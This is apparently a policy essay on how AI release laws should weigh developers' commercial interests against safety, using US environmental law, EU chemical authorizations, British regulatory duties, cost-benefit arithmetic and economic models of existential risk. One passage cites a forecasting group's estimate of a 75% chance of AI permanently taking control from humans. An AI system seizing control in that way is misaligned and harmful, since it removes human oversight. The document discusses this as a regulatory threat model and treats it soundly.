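A duty to consider several factors also protects companies, because it stops a regulator from ignoring their costs. Under the Clean Air Act's hazardous-pollutant program, the EPA may regulate power stations' emissions of mercury and similar pollutants only if it finds this "appropriate and necessary", a condition that doesn't apply to most other sources of toxic air pollution. In 2012 the EPA made that finding and said that cost was irrelevant to it. Its own analysis put the cost to power stations at $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could quantify from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves were only $4–6 million a year, though there were many it couldn't quantify. Controls on those pollutants also reduce soot and other harmful emissions, and counting this raised the estimated benefits to $37–90 billion a year.

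In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA had acted unlawfully by not considering cost when it decided to regulate. Justice Scalia had written the 2001 opinion forbidding the agency to consider cost in setting air quality standards, but the law in that case called for standards "requisite to protect the public health," which he read as concerning health alone. The provision in *Michigan* used the word "appropriate," which he said naturally covers every relevant factor, including cost. Justice Kagan agreed in dissent that a regulation adopted with no thought of cost would be unreasonable, but thought the EPA had considered it enough later, when it set the emission limits. Scalia replied that this was like deciding to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price because one plans to think about it when choosing the sound system.

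A drafter can therefore bring commercial interests into an AI law by accident. *Environmental Law Leading Case*, an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, reads the decision as treating cost as central to nearly all reasonable regulation. If Congress told an agency to block a model's release when "appropriate", developers would have a strong argument that the agency had to consider their losses.

The Court didn't tell the EPA how much weight to give cost, or require it to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage. The EPA's later decisions are the closest thing to an experiment on what a duty to consider cost does. In its *Supplemental Finding That It Is Appropriate and Necessary to Regulate* (2016), the EPA considered cost and concluded that regulation was still appropriate and necessary. Under President Trump, the EPA (2020) said it was correcting flaws in the 2016 finding and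 decided that regulation was not appropriate and necessary. Under President Biden, it reversed that decision.

The statute and the duty to consider cost stayed the same throughout. The final reversal, the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023), criticizes the 2020 method for giving too little weight to harms that nobody could express in money. The 2023 method gave substantial weight to those harms and to the people most exposed to them, such as unborn children and communities that depend on local fish. The agency also had new evidence that power stations had spent much less on compliance than it had predicted. But it admitted that weighing these factors was a judgment on which "different decision-makers, can arrive at different conclusions".

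These reversals did little immediate damage because power stations were already complying with the emission limits, which stayed in force. An AI regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have no similar protection. If a new administration weighed the same factors differently and approved the release of a dangerous model, a later administration could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

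### How Europe authorizes dangerous chemicals

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, defines the role of commercial interests more carefully. Once officials put a substance of very high concern on the law's authorization list, companies may not sell or use it after a set date unless the European Commission authorizes a particular use. Under Article 60(2), the Commission must grant an authorization if the applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk. If the applicant can't show this, the Commission may still authorize the use under Article 60(4), but only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to health or the environment and there is no suitable alternative.

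The Commission takes advice from two expert committees, one on risk and one on economics, and puts its draft decision to a vote of the member states. "Socio-economic benefits" is a broad phrase, and the Commission must also consider the socio-economic implications of a refusal, so an applicant can cite lost sales and jobs as well as the product's usefulness to its customers. The condition on alternatives is narrower and easier for an outsider to check.

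Applicants usually succeed. The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) lists 14 authorizations granted and one refused for the plasticizers DEHP and DBP, diarsenic trioxide, three lead chromate compounds and the flame retardant HBCDD. The courts later annulled one of the 14, and companies withdrew five other applications. CDX, a regulatory news service, notes that the list also shows refused or withdrawn applications for some uses of chromium trioxide, a metal-plating chemical.

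A high success rate doesn't prove that the Commission is lax. Companies with poor cases may switch to another substance instead of applying. The count also mixes the two routes, and it doesn't show how many uses or tonnes each decision covered. The Commission sometimes gives applicants less than they asked for, as when it partially granted an application in February (European Commission, 2026). But in IPEN's *EU court closes door unjustified use dangerous chemicals*, Frida Hök of the campaign group ChemSec says the Commission and national governments were "extremely permissive" until a court ruling in 2021.

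That ruling concerned two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red, that manufacturers use in road markings and in paint for bridges, cranes and warning signs. The pigments can cause cancer and harm human reproduction, and the EU banned their unauthorized sale and use from May 21, 2015. DCC Maastricht, part of a Canadian group, applied for authorization of six uses of each pigment in November 2013, just early enough for sales to continue after the ban date until the Commission decided.

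There was good evidence that users could manage without the pigments in at least one of those uses. Two member states and Norway told the committee of national officials that nobody used them in yellow road paint on their territory, and one of the two had banned them from road markings 20 years earlier. The committee approved the authorization anyway, by 23 votes to 3 with 2 abstentions. In September 2016 the Commission accepted that the company had not adequately controlled the risk, but authorized all six uses under Article 60(4). It allowed sales of up to 3,000 tonnes a year, on condition that customers used the pigments only where nothing else performed as well. Customers had until the following June to explain why they needed them, so the Commission collected some of the evidence on alternatives after it had granted the authorization.

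Sweden, which had voted against the authorization, challenged it in court. The EU's General Court annulled it in March 2019 because the Commission had made a legal error in examining whether alternatives were available. The Commission appealed, arguing that the court had set an impossible standard of proof, since every scientific assessment involves some uncertainty. The Commission admitted that alternatives were on the market, but it had considered them unsuitable if they performed even slightly worse.

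In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice dismissed almost all of the appeal. It held that an applicant need not prove with absolute certainty that there are no alternatives. But the applicant bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must verify that the applicant has met it.

Sweden won because Article 60(4) contained a condition, separate from the weighing test, that no amount of economic benefit could satisfy. It therefore did not need to persuade the judges that the danger from the pigments outweighed their economic benefits. If the weighing test had been the only condition, Sweden would have had a much harder case, since courts leave officials wide discretion over such judgments.

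The victory took a long time to have any effect. VATupdate's *ECJ Research and technological development C-389/19 P Commission vs Sweden* (2021) reproduces the Court's order, which kept the authorization's effects in place until the Commission made a new decision. The Commission published its refusal in March 2022, nearly seven years after the ban date and two months before the review period it had originally set for four of the six uses was due to end.

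Delay also weakened the rule in a way that hurt companies that deserved its help. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) quotes agency official Anne-Marie Vass as saying that it should pay to lead the way in replacing hazardous substances. Firms selling safer pigments also had a commercial interest in seeing the law enforced.

The Court of Justice annulled an authorization for certain uses of chromium trioxide in April 2023, this time at the request of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*. CDX reports that the Commission has nevertheless extended many other chromium authorizations to July 2030.

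The European Commission's published reasons can be very brief. In a February 2026 notice, it explained an authorization in a single sentence that repeated the two conditions in Article 60(4) and said that the application met them. The full decision is on its website, but competitors and patients cannot learn from the summary how the Commission judged the benefits. In October 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticized the Commission's delays and the secrecy of the national officials' discussions. Delays help any applicant who may keep selling while waiting for a decision. Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions* reports that the Commission blamed the delays largely on a surge in applications, denied being lenient and offered to consider publishing more detailed minutes.

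### Growth duties in Britain

Britain, by contrast, has added commercial factors to the work of regulators whose main job is protection. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires many of them to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. In particular, they must consider the importance of acting only when needed and in a proportionate way. Under government guidance, the duty doesn't justify pursuing growth at the expense of necessary protections. Ministers extended the duty to the energy, water and telecoms regulators in 2024.

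After *Tesco*, this duty requires little. A regulator complies if it genuinely considers growth, whether it then grants or refuses a company's request. The duty's effect on particular decisions is also hard to isolate, because a regulator that approves a project usually has other reasons for doing so. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, which reviewed British regulators in 2024, was more worried about the accumulation of duties. It found that governments had given regulators more and more objectives with too little guidance on how to choose between them. Each added objective makes it easier for an official to justify whatever she decides.

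Parliament gave the financial regulators a different kind of duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 set a secondary objective for the Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that keeps banks and insurers sound. They must, so far as reasonably possible, facilitate the international competitiveness of the economy, especially the financial sector, and the economy's growth in the medium to long term. This is stronger than a duty to have regard, because the regulators must advance the objective rather than just consider it, but it ranks below their primary objectives.

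The new objective's effects are hard to identify. The regulators abolished the cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, two months after the objective took effect, but the government had announced the abolition a year earlier. Although the change looks like a concession to competitiveness, Bank of England officials had long argued that the cap made banks less safe because it encouraged them to raise fixed salaries, which are harder to cut in a bad year.

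In June 2025 another House of Lords committee, on financial services regulation, reviewed the objective's first two years. It found that the regulators' cautious culture and burdensome processes were still holding back growth, and it called for a change of culture. For someone who prioritizes safety, this criticism is mildly encouraging evidence that a legal ranking of objectives can hold, since the regulators had not simply begun to put growth first.

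The evidence is only mild because ministers can also shift the balance without changing the statute. In November 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the City of London that rules made after the 2008 financial crisis had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk, and she sent the regulators new letters setting out the government's priorities. A regulator whose leaders depend on ministers for reappointment will take such a letter seriously, however the statute ranks the regulator's objectives.

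### Making a demoted factor bind

Drafters can keep commercial interests as a factor and still limit their influence. The most direct method is to state an order of priority. In planning law, for example, section 18A of the Scottish planning act, which the House of Lords considered in the *Edinburgh* case, required officials to follow the local development plan unless other considerations indicated otherwise. This made the plan the default, where previously it had been one consideration among many. An AI law could similarly make refusal the default for a model that fails a safety test. But if any "other considerations" can justify an exception, the company only needs a stronger argument. To prevent commercial interests from overriding the default, the law has to specify which considerations can displace it.

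The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is poor, as it often will be in AI. If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, missing evidence favors release, whereas under Article 60(4) it counts against the applicant. ChemSec's *The Swedish Government sued the EU Commission* (2019) puts the applicant's burden first among the principles it draws from the pigments case. This burden suits frontier AI because the developer holds most of the evidence. A small developer may struggle to assemble evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could produce easily, but the regulator could reduce that problem by running some of the tests itself.

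Published reasons matter mostly because they give anyone challenging a decision something to attack. The legal standard for them can be quite low. In *Bolton Metropolitan District Council and Others v Secretary of State* (1995), a dispute over a shopping centre, the House of Lords required a minister to explain his conclusions on the "principal important controversial issues", but not to mention every argument. An AI regulator could meet that standard with a few careful paragraphs. A statute should therefore list what the reasons must contain, including the evidence on each safety requirement and any commercial argument that the regulator accepted. Otherwise officials may just repeat the legal test, as the Commission did in its February notice.

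None of this has much force unless someone can go to court. A developer can be expected to challenge a refusal because it has money at stake and lawyers available, but nobody has the same incentive to challenge a permission. In the pigments case, campaign groups asked the Commission to review its decision in 2016, and it refused. ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) explains that the groups then had to sue as well, while Sweden brought the case that overturned the authorization. An AI law should give a similar right to challenge permissions to public bodies with the resources to use it, such as state attorneys general, and to groups representing people whom the model could harm. Developers would object that rivals could use lawsuits to delay them. A short deadline for bringing a case would limit this risk.

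The following clause would not bind a regulator:

> In deciding whether to permit the release of a model, the Authority shall have regard to the protection of the public, the costs to the developer, and the desirability of innovation and economic growth.

This one would:

The regulator should not permit the release of a model unless the developer has shown that it meets every safety requirement set out in the statute. The regulator may consider the developer's costs and revenue only when choosing between measures that meet a requirement equally well. It should publish its findings on each requirement, with the evidence, at least 21 days before the permission takes effect. A state attorney general, or an organization representing people whom the release could harm, should be able to ask the court to set aside a permission that breaches these rules. If one of them does so within those 21 days,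 the permission should not take effect until the court has ruled on whether to suspend it.

Suppose outside testers get a new model to give substantial help with making a pathogen, so it fails a test that the Schedule requires it to pass. The developer says that retraining the model would take three months and cost it $4 billion in sales. Under the first clause, an official could record the danger, the $4 billion and the value of innovation, and then either permit or refuse the release. A court would ask whether she had considered all three factors and whether her decision was rational, and it would probably uphold either decision.

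Under the second clause she would have to refuse regardless of the $4 billion, because the model fails a requirement. Commercial interests could still influence how the company makes the model safe. If the developer showed that a filter it could install in two weeks stopped the testers as reliably as retraining, she could accept the filter.

The second clause still leaves room for judgment, because someone has to decide whether the developer has "shown" that testers fail. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical evidence, so a sympathetic official could accept a weak test and publish a plausible justification for it. A precise Schedule makes this harder. The clause also gives no weight to benefits to users. If a model could greatly speed up cancer research, a legislature might reasonably want that to count. It could add an exception like Article 60(4) for models whose benefit to users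 outweighs the danger, and it should define that benefit to exclude the developer's revenue.

Such an exception would also need a condition about alternatives, because that was the part of Article 60(4) that Sweden could enforce. For AI, the alternative might be an older model, or the same model restricted to vetted researchers. The statute would have to specify how much loss of performance users should accept. In the pigments case, the Commission took the position that any loss of performance ruled out an alternative. Under that approach, a new model that outperformed its predecessor at any useful task would have no suitable alternative, and every developer could claim the exception.

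## Putting numbers on the ranking

The weight a law gives to a developer's profit affects only some release decisions. If a model is extremely dangerous or almost harmless, a regulator will reach the same decision under nearly any rule. The example below uses invented figures to show how wide the range between these extremes is.

A developer has a model ready for release. Releasing it now would carry a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to the public. Another 90 days of testing and repairs would cut that chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm by $3 billion, from $5 billion to $2 billion. The delay would also cost the developer $2 billion in profit and users $2.5 billion in benefit, measured as the model's value to them beyond the price they pay.

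### One decision under each rule

Under full cost-benefit analysis, the regulator compares the $3 billion of avoided harm with the combined loss of $4.5 billion and allows the release. If she is legally required to leave out the developer's loss, she compares $3 billion with the remaining $2.5 billion and orders the delay.

A law could also tell her to count part of the developer's loss. She would then order the delay if

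*r* × *H* > *U* + *w* × *D*

where *r* is the reduction in the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *U* is the users' loss, *D* is the developer's lost profit and *w* is the weight on that profit, from 0 to 1. In this example the two sides are equal when *w* is 0.25. If she counts a dollar of the developer's profit as less than 25 cents, she orders the delay.

| Rule | Test on the invented figures | Result |
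|---|---|---|
| Full cost-benefit analysis | $3bn of harm avoided, $4.5bn lost | Release now |
| One factor among several | The official chooses the weight | Either |
| Developer's loss left out | $3bn of harm avoided, $2.5bn lost | Delay |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | The developer's cost is 0.67 times the harm avoided | Delay |
| Feasibility limit | A $2bn loss would not destroy the industry | Delay |
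| Safety floor of 0.3% | 0.5% fails, 0.2% passes | Delay, then release |
| Safety floor of 0.1% | 0.5% and 0.2% both fail | No release, even after 90 days |

A rule that excludes cost works like a safety floor here, because only the limit matters. A general declaration that health comes first favors the delay if the regulator finds the evidence for the 0.5% figure strong enough.

The decision depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, with each tenth of a percentage point worth $1 billion. If the delay cuts the risk by less than 0.25 points, the users' loss alone outweighs the benefit, and the regulator should allow the release even if she ignores the developer's profit. If it cuts the risk by more than 0.45 points, she should order the delay even if she counts all of that profit. Leaving out the profit changes her decision only when the reduction is between those two figures.

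That range is 0.2 percentage points wide, which is the developer's loss divided by the size of the harm. The ranking therefore matters most when a delay is very expensive for the developer and the possible harm is moderate. If the harm were $10 trillion, the range would shrink to between 0.025 and 0.045 percentage points, and nobody could estimate a delay's effect that precisely.

A regulator can also combine a safety floor with a cost test above it. Suppose the risk falls steadily during the 90 days. It would reach a floor of 0.3% after 60 days, and the regulator would ignore cost until then. The remaining 30 days would avoid another $1 billion of expected harm but cost $1.5 billion, a third of the total, so under full cost-benefit analysis she would allow the release on day 60. If she left out the developer's share, the cost of those 30 days would fall to $0.83 billion, and she would wait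 until day 90. With a floor of 0.1%, the developer would need 120 days at the same pace, whatever the cost.

### How large a disproportion is gross

The British gross disproportion test requires deciding what ratio of cost to benefit, or disproportion factor, counts as gross. HSE says its nuclear safety staff start from figures it gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE has no formula for choosing a factor, and inspectors decide case by case.

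HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at the 2003 values HSE uses for deaths and injuries. The owner might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate it, because HSE considers it unlikely that an owner would have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, even for an accident this severe.

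The checklist counts only costs to the company, not costs to the public. In the AI example, it would count the developer's $2 billion and ignore the users' $2.5 billion. A drafter trying to keep commercial interests from outweighing safety would do the reverse. The checklist would still require the delay by a wide margin. Even if the regulator added the users' loss, the total cost would be only 1.5 times the harm avoided, well short of 3 times.

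The factor has a much larger effect than leaving out the developer's profit. If the regulator counts only the developer's cost and uses a factor of 3, it would order the delay if doing so cut the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. With a factor of 10, the threshold would be 0.02 points. A drafter who adopts this test should therefore set the factor, or at least a minimum for it, in the statute, because an official who can choose between 2 and 10 has most of the discretion the test was supposed to remove.

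HSE also sets an upper limit on risk, which the test lacks. Its inspectors won't accept a cost-benefit analysis as justification for an intolerable risk. They also won't accept one as a reason to ignore established good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

### Which losses are real costs

The developer's $2 billion is lost profit. A company will prefer to quote lost revenue, which is larger. Suppose the developer would have sold $6 billion of services during the 90 days and spent $4 billion to provide them. If it can avoid that spending, the delay costs it $2 billion.

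If the company has already leased the computing power and must pay for it anyway, it loses nearly the whole $6 billion. But it can still use the chips to serve customers on an older model or to run safety tests, so society loses only the difference between what the chips would have produced and what they produce instead. A regulator should therefore ask for lost revenue minus both the costs that the delay avoids and the value of whatever else the company does with its equipment.

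HSE also distinguishes lost output from deferred output. If engineers stop an oil platform for repairs, the oil is still in the field, so the owner may count only the interest on the delayed income and some operating costs. If a 90-day delay only postponed the AI developer's $2 billion of profit, interest at 3.5% a year would come to about $17 million. A developer could fairly reply that, unlike oil, its model may become obsolete on the same date whether or not the release is late, because a competitor releases a better one. The developer would then lose 90 days of sales. The regulator therefore needs evidence about how long earlier models kept selling.

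Sales lost to a rival are largely a transfer, so the country as a whole loses little if both companies are domestic. In the example, if rivals gain half of the developer's lost profit, the loss to society is $1 billion from that source and $3.5 billion in total, so the release still passes. If rivals gain more than three-quarters, the total falls below $3 billion and even full cost-benefit analysis supports the delay. A weight of 0.25 on the developer's loss can therefore reflect rivals' gains rather than hostility to profit. Users who switch to a rival also lose less, because they lose only the difference in value between the two products.

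This argument is much weaker if the rival's model is just as dangerous, because the risk then moves with the customers who switch. Suppose half the risk that the delay avoids moves to another company's model. The delay then avoids only $1.5 billion of expected harm, which is less than the users' loss of $2.5 billion, even if the regulator gives the developer's profit no weight. If competitors' models can do the same damage, the regulator should apply the same requirement to all of them. Fewer sales would then move between companies, so more of each developer's loss would be a real cost to society, but the delay would also remove more of the risk.

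### Trading growth against survival

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the development of AI as a whole, where the harm could be human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. In the model, society should keep running the AI as long as the annual risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is less than the growth rate. For the average American, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

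With an annual risk of 1%, society should stop when the multiple reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling, as many economic models assume, society stops after 4.5 years at most, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk.

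An annual risk of 2% reverses the decision. Six times 2% is 12%, which exceeds the 10% growth rate, so society should never start. The conclusion depends on whether the annual risk is 1% or 2%, and on a judgment about how much very rich people benefit from becoming richer.

The one major exception to the cautious results is the case where AI also lengthens lives. Jones finds that a much larger risk can then be worth taking, because people gain years of life rather than just extra consumption, which they value less as they consume more. This is the best argument for counting medical benefits in a release decision. It does not support giving weight to the developer's profit, which the model does not count separately.

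Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took AI development as given and asked what society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. He then allowed for the possibility that the spending would achieve little.

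In his main case, there is a one-time 1% risk that AI causes extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output on safety each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no value to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the spending figure to 29.5%.

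The answer can also be zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if safety spending is only a fifth as effective as he assumed. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. A company that wants to avoid a costly precaution would do better to argue that the precaution won't work than that it costs too much.

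The developer's profit matters little when the harm is extinction. At the same $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A delay that costs $4.5 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than about one in 760,000. If the regulator ignores the developer's $2 billion, the threshold is about one in 1.4 million. Anyone who thinks the delay would reduce the risk by even one in 100,000 should support it, however much they care about profit. For the worst harms, then, how a law ranks commercial interests matters much less than whether officials believe that the harm is possible and that the delay would help prevent it.

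### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason for delay that the release example leaves out. Delay may let society learn whether a technology is dangerous before depending on it. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one.

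In the model, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times an affected industry's output, and leaves half of the industries that adopted the technology unable to abandon it. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with those where it could do least damage. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

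In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth enlarges the disaster as well as the benefit. And when most of the benefit lies in the distant future, a short delay sacrifices only a small part of it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers they chose. At their discount rate of 4% a year, a dollar of annual income is worth $500 today if it grows at 3.8% a year, compared with about $71 if it grows at 2.6%. They ask readers to interpret the results with caution, and the 60-year figure is much less reliable than the general argument for going slowly.

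In this model, companies adopt the technology too fast because they receive all the income from it but bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a tax on each industry equal to the expected damage that falls on others. The companies' profits still count in full, since they are part of what society produces. On this reasoning, a rule that ignores profit is a rough substitute for making companies pay for the harm they risk. If regulators don't know enough to set a separate tax for each industry, they can let low-risk industries adopt freely and bar high-risk ones until a later date, which resembles a release gate.

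The model gives less support to a short pause spent only waiting. Under its assumptions, 90 days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to only about 19.8%. A short delay is valuable because of the tests and repairs people do during it, so a regulator who orders one should specify them.

Society may also learn mostly by using the technology, a possibility that Acemoglu and Lensman leave to later research. Gan notes that in a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans, such learning generally favors faster adoption. That is a good argument for releasing a model first to a small group of customers whose use the developer can monitor, but a weaker one for general release, especially if nobody can withdraw the model afterward.

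### A ceiling on risk

A regulator could forbid any company to exceed a stated level of risk, without calculating the benefits. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, outlines such a rule. Its example limits each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to 1% a month.

The group considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from humans. With regulation, it estimates that the United States could reduce the chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. Divided evenly among three companies over 18 months, a 40% risk comes to a little under 1% a month for each. If regulation lengthened the period by a year, which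 is about as long as the group thinks the US could slow down alone, each company could add only about 0.6% a month without exceeding the same total.

The group itself calls this limit enormously high. It cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% risk per month, spread over the hours in the month, is about 14,000 times that rate, and the AI failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The comparison is only rough, because many aircraft fly at once and engineers have long records from which to estimate how often parts fail. Still, it shows that the AI limit is not safe by the standards of other industries.

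The 1% limit is what the group thinks the United States can achieve without losing its lead, and the group would consider relaxing it if China sped up. A company couldn't cite its own profits as a reason to exceed the limit, but competition between countries would already have influenced it. A legislature that adopted the number should disclose that influence, because the public would otherwise take the number for a judgment about how much danger is acceptable.

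A ceiling also permits any risk below it. A company with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction next month would comply with the 1% limit. If a delay costing $4.5 billion could cut that chance to 0.2%, the expected value of the American lives saved would alone be more than 2,000 times the cost. A ceiling therefore needs a second rule, such as the gross disproportion test, that makes companies keep reducing the risk once they are below the limit.

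Someone also has to measure the risk. AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate it in advance, and that the government average their estimates. It admits that such estimates are subjective, that companies would press the assessors to lower them, and that an ill-intentioned government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety work would be easier to check, though the group considers it a cruder tool.

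### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Critics can object that all these calculations rest on invented probabilities, and the economists largely agree. Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and his advice changes completely between them. Asking experts doesn't settle the matter, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and 10% with another. If wording can shift the estimate by five percentage points, a difference of 0.2 points between two rules is far too small to detect.

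One reply is to test many values, as Jones did by running 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. Society should spend at least 1% of its output on AI safety in 65% of the simulations and nothing in 33%. Average recommended spending was 8.1% of output. This answers the complaint that he picked one convenient number. But he also picked the ranges, so someone who thinks the risk is almost certainly below 0.1% has no reason to accept the average.

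A regulator can also work backward from the costs, which are easier to estimate than the danger. In the release example, she only has to decide whether the reduction in risk is below 0.25 points, above 0.45 or somewhere between. This helps when the evidence points clearly one way, for example if testers have just found a serious flaw that the developer can repair in 90 days, but it helps very little if her estimate runs from 0.03 to 3 points.

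For such cases Gan uses minimax regret, which needs a range of outcomes but no probability for each. The regulator works out each choice's maximum regret, meaning the most by which it could turn out worse than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the choice where that figure is smallest. Suppose the delay could reduce the risk by anything from zero to one percentage point. If she orders it and it achieves nothing, society loses $4.5 billion, which is the regret. If she allows the release and the delay would have removed the full point, society bears $10 billion of expected harm to save $4.5 billion, a regret of $5.5 billion. She should therefore order the delay.

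On these figures, the method favors delay whenever the largest plausible reduction exceeds 0.9 points, or 0.5 points if she leaves out the developer's loss. The decision then depends on what counts as plausible, and a developer and a safety campaigner will disagree about that too. But the method narrows the argument to one question that outside testers can investigate.

Uncertainty can also count against whoever wants to avoid a precaution. Under HSE's guidance, a company whose figures could be wrong by a factor of three has no compelling case for omitting a safety measure unless it has used the most cautious values or the cost is more than three times the threshold for gross disproportion. If that threshold is three times the benefit, a company that hasn't used the most cautious values would have to show that the cost is more than nine times the benefit. A rule like this would give an AI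 developer a reason to produce the evidence it holds.

Taken literally, though, the approach could require almost any precaution. If estimates of an AI disaster could be wrong by a factor of 100, a developer would have to show that a precaution cost more than 300 times its expected benefit. A regulator could demand very expensive protection against a danger that somebody had only imagined. The regulator should have to identify some evidence, such as a test result or an incident involving a similar model, before the uncertainty counts against the developer.

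Officials make these judgments even when they refuse to use numbers. A regulator who allows the release in the example, after counting everyone's losses, has acted as if the delay would cut the risk by less than 0.45 points. An AI law could require her to publish, with her decision, that figure and the costs she used to calculate it. She would not have to claim to know the true probability, and outside experts could explain why they thought the delay would reduce the risk by more or less than that figure.

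## When a firm's financial health affects safety

The calculations above treat a developer's lost profit as a cost that a regulator may count or ignore, but losing money could also make the developer more dangerous. The benefits of safety spending are slow to appear and hard to see, so managers who are short of cash may cut that spending before they cut anything customers would notice. A regulator who ignored a developer's finances could therefore cause the harm she was trying to prevent, which is the strongest argument for giving commercial viability some weight.

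### Airlines and factories

Early studies of American airlines found little support for this argument. Devra Golbe's 1986 study found little correlation between an airline's finances and its accidents. Like others of the time, it covered only a short period and only the major carriers' domestic flights before deregulation in 1978. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, replied that accidents are so rare that samples this small could easily miss a real effect.

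She collected data on 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. She used the earlier year's margin because an accident can itself reduce an airline's margin. After adjusting for differences such as flight length and experience, she found that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

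This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, so it is probably not explained by some managers being good at both profit and safety. The effect was strongest at the smallest airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect at the six largest, including American, Delta and United. She suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or because inspectors watch them more closely. The leading AI developers can also raise money, but no inspector watches them as closely as the aviation authorities watch Delta.

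Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so studies of them can detect smaller effects of a company's finances on safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt-to-assets ratio was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. This difference is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a union or of a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

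Companies with more debt might have more injuries only because they own more heavy machinery, which causes injuries and is also good collateral for loans. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. They compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones and estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would lower the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three results, though each could have its own.

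However, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. If they are right, an AI regulator who checks only for violations could miss a struggling developer's first cuts to safety spending.

Pressure from lenders can also reduce safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its creditors the power to press for lower costs.

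### Pressure without poverty

A company can have plenty of money and still be under pressure to reach a target. In 2017, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injury rates at American companies with stock analysts' forecasts of their earnings. Companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast had higher injury rates than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. A lack of money can't explain this, because the companies that missed had done worse. They linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to cuts in the kinds of spending that managers could easily postpone.

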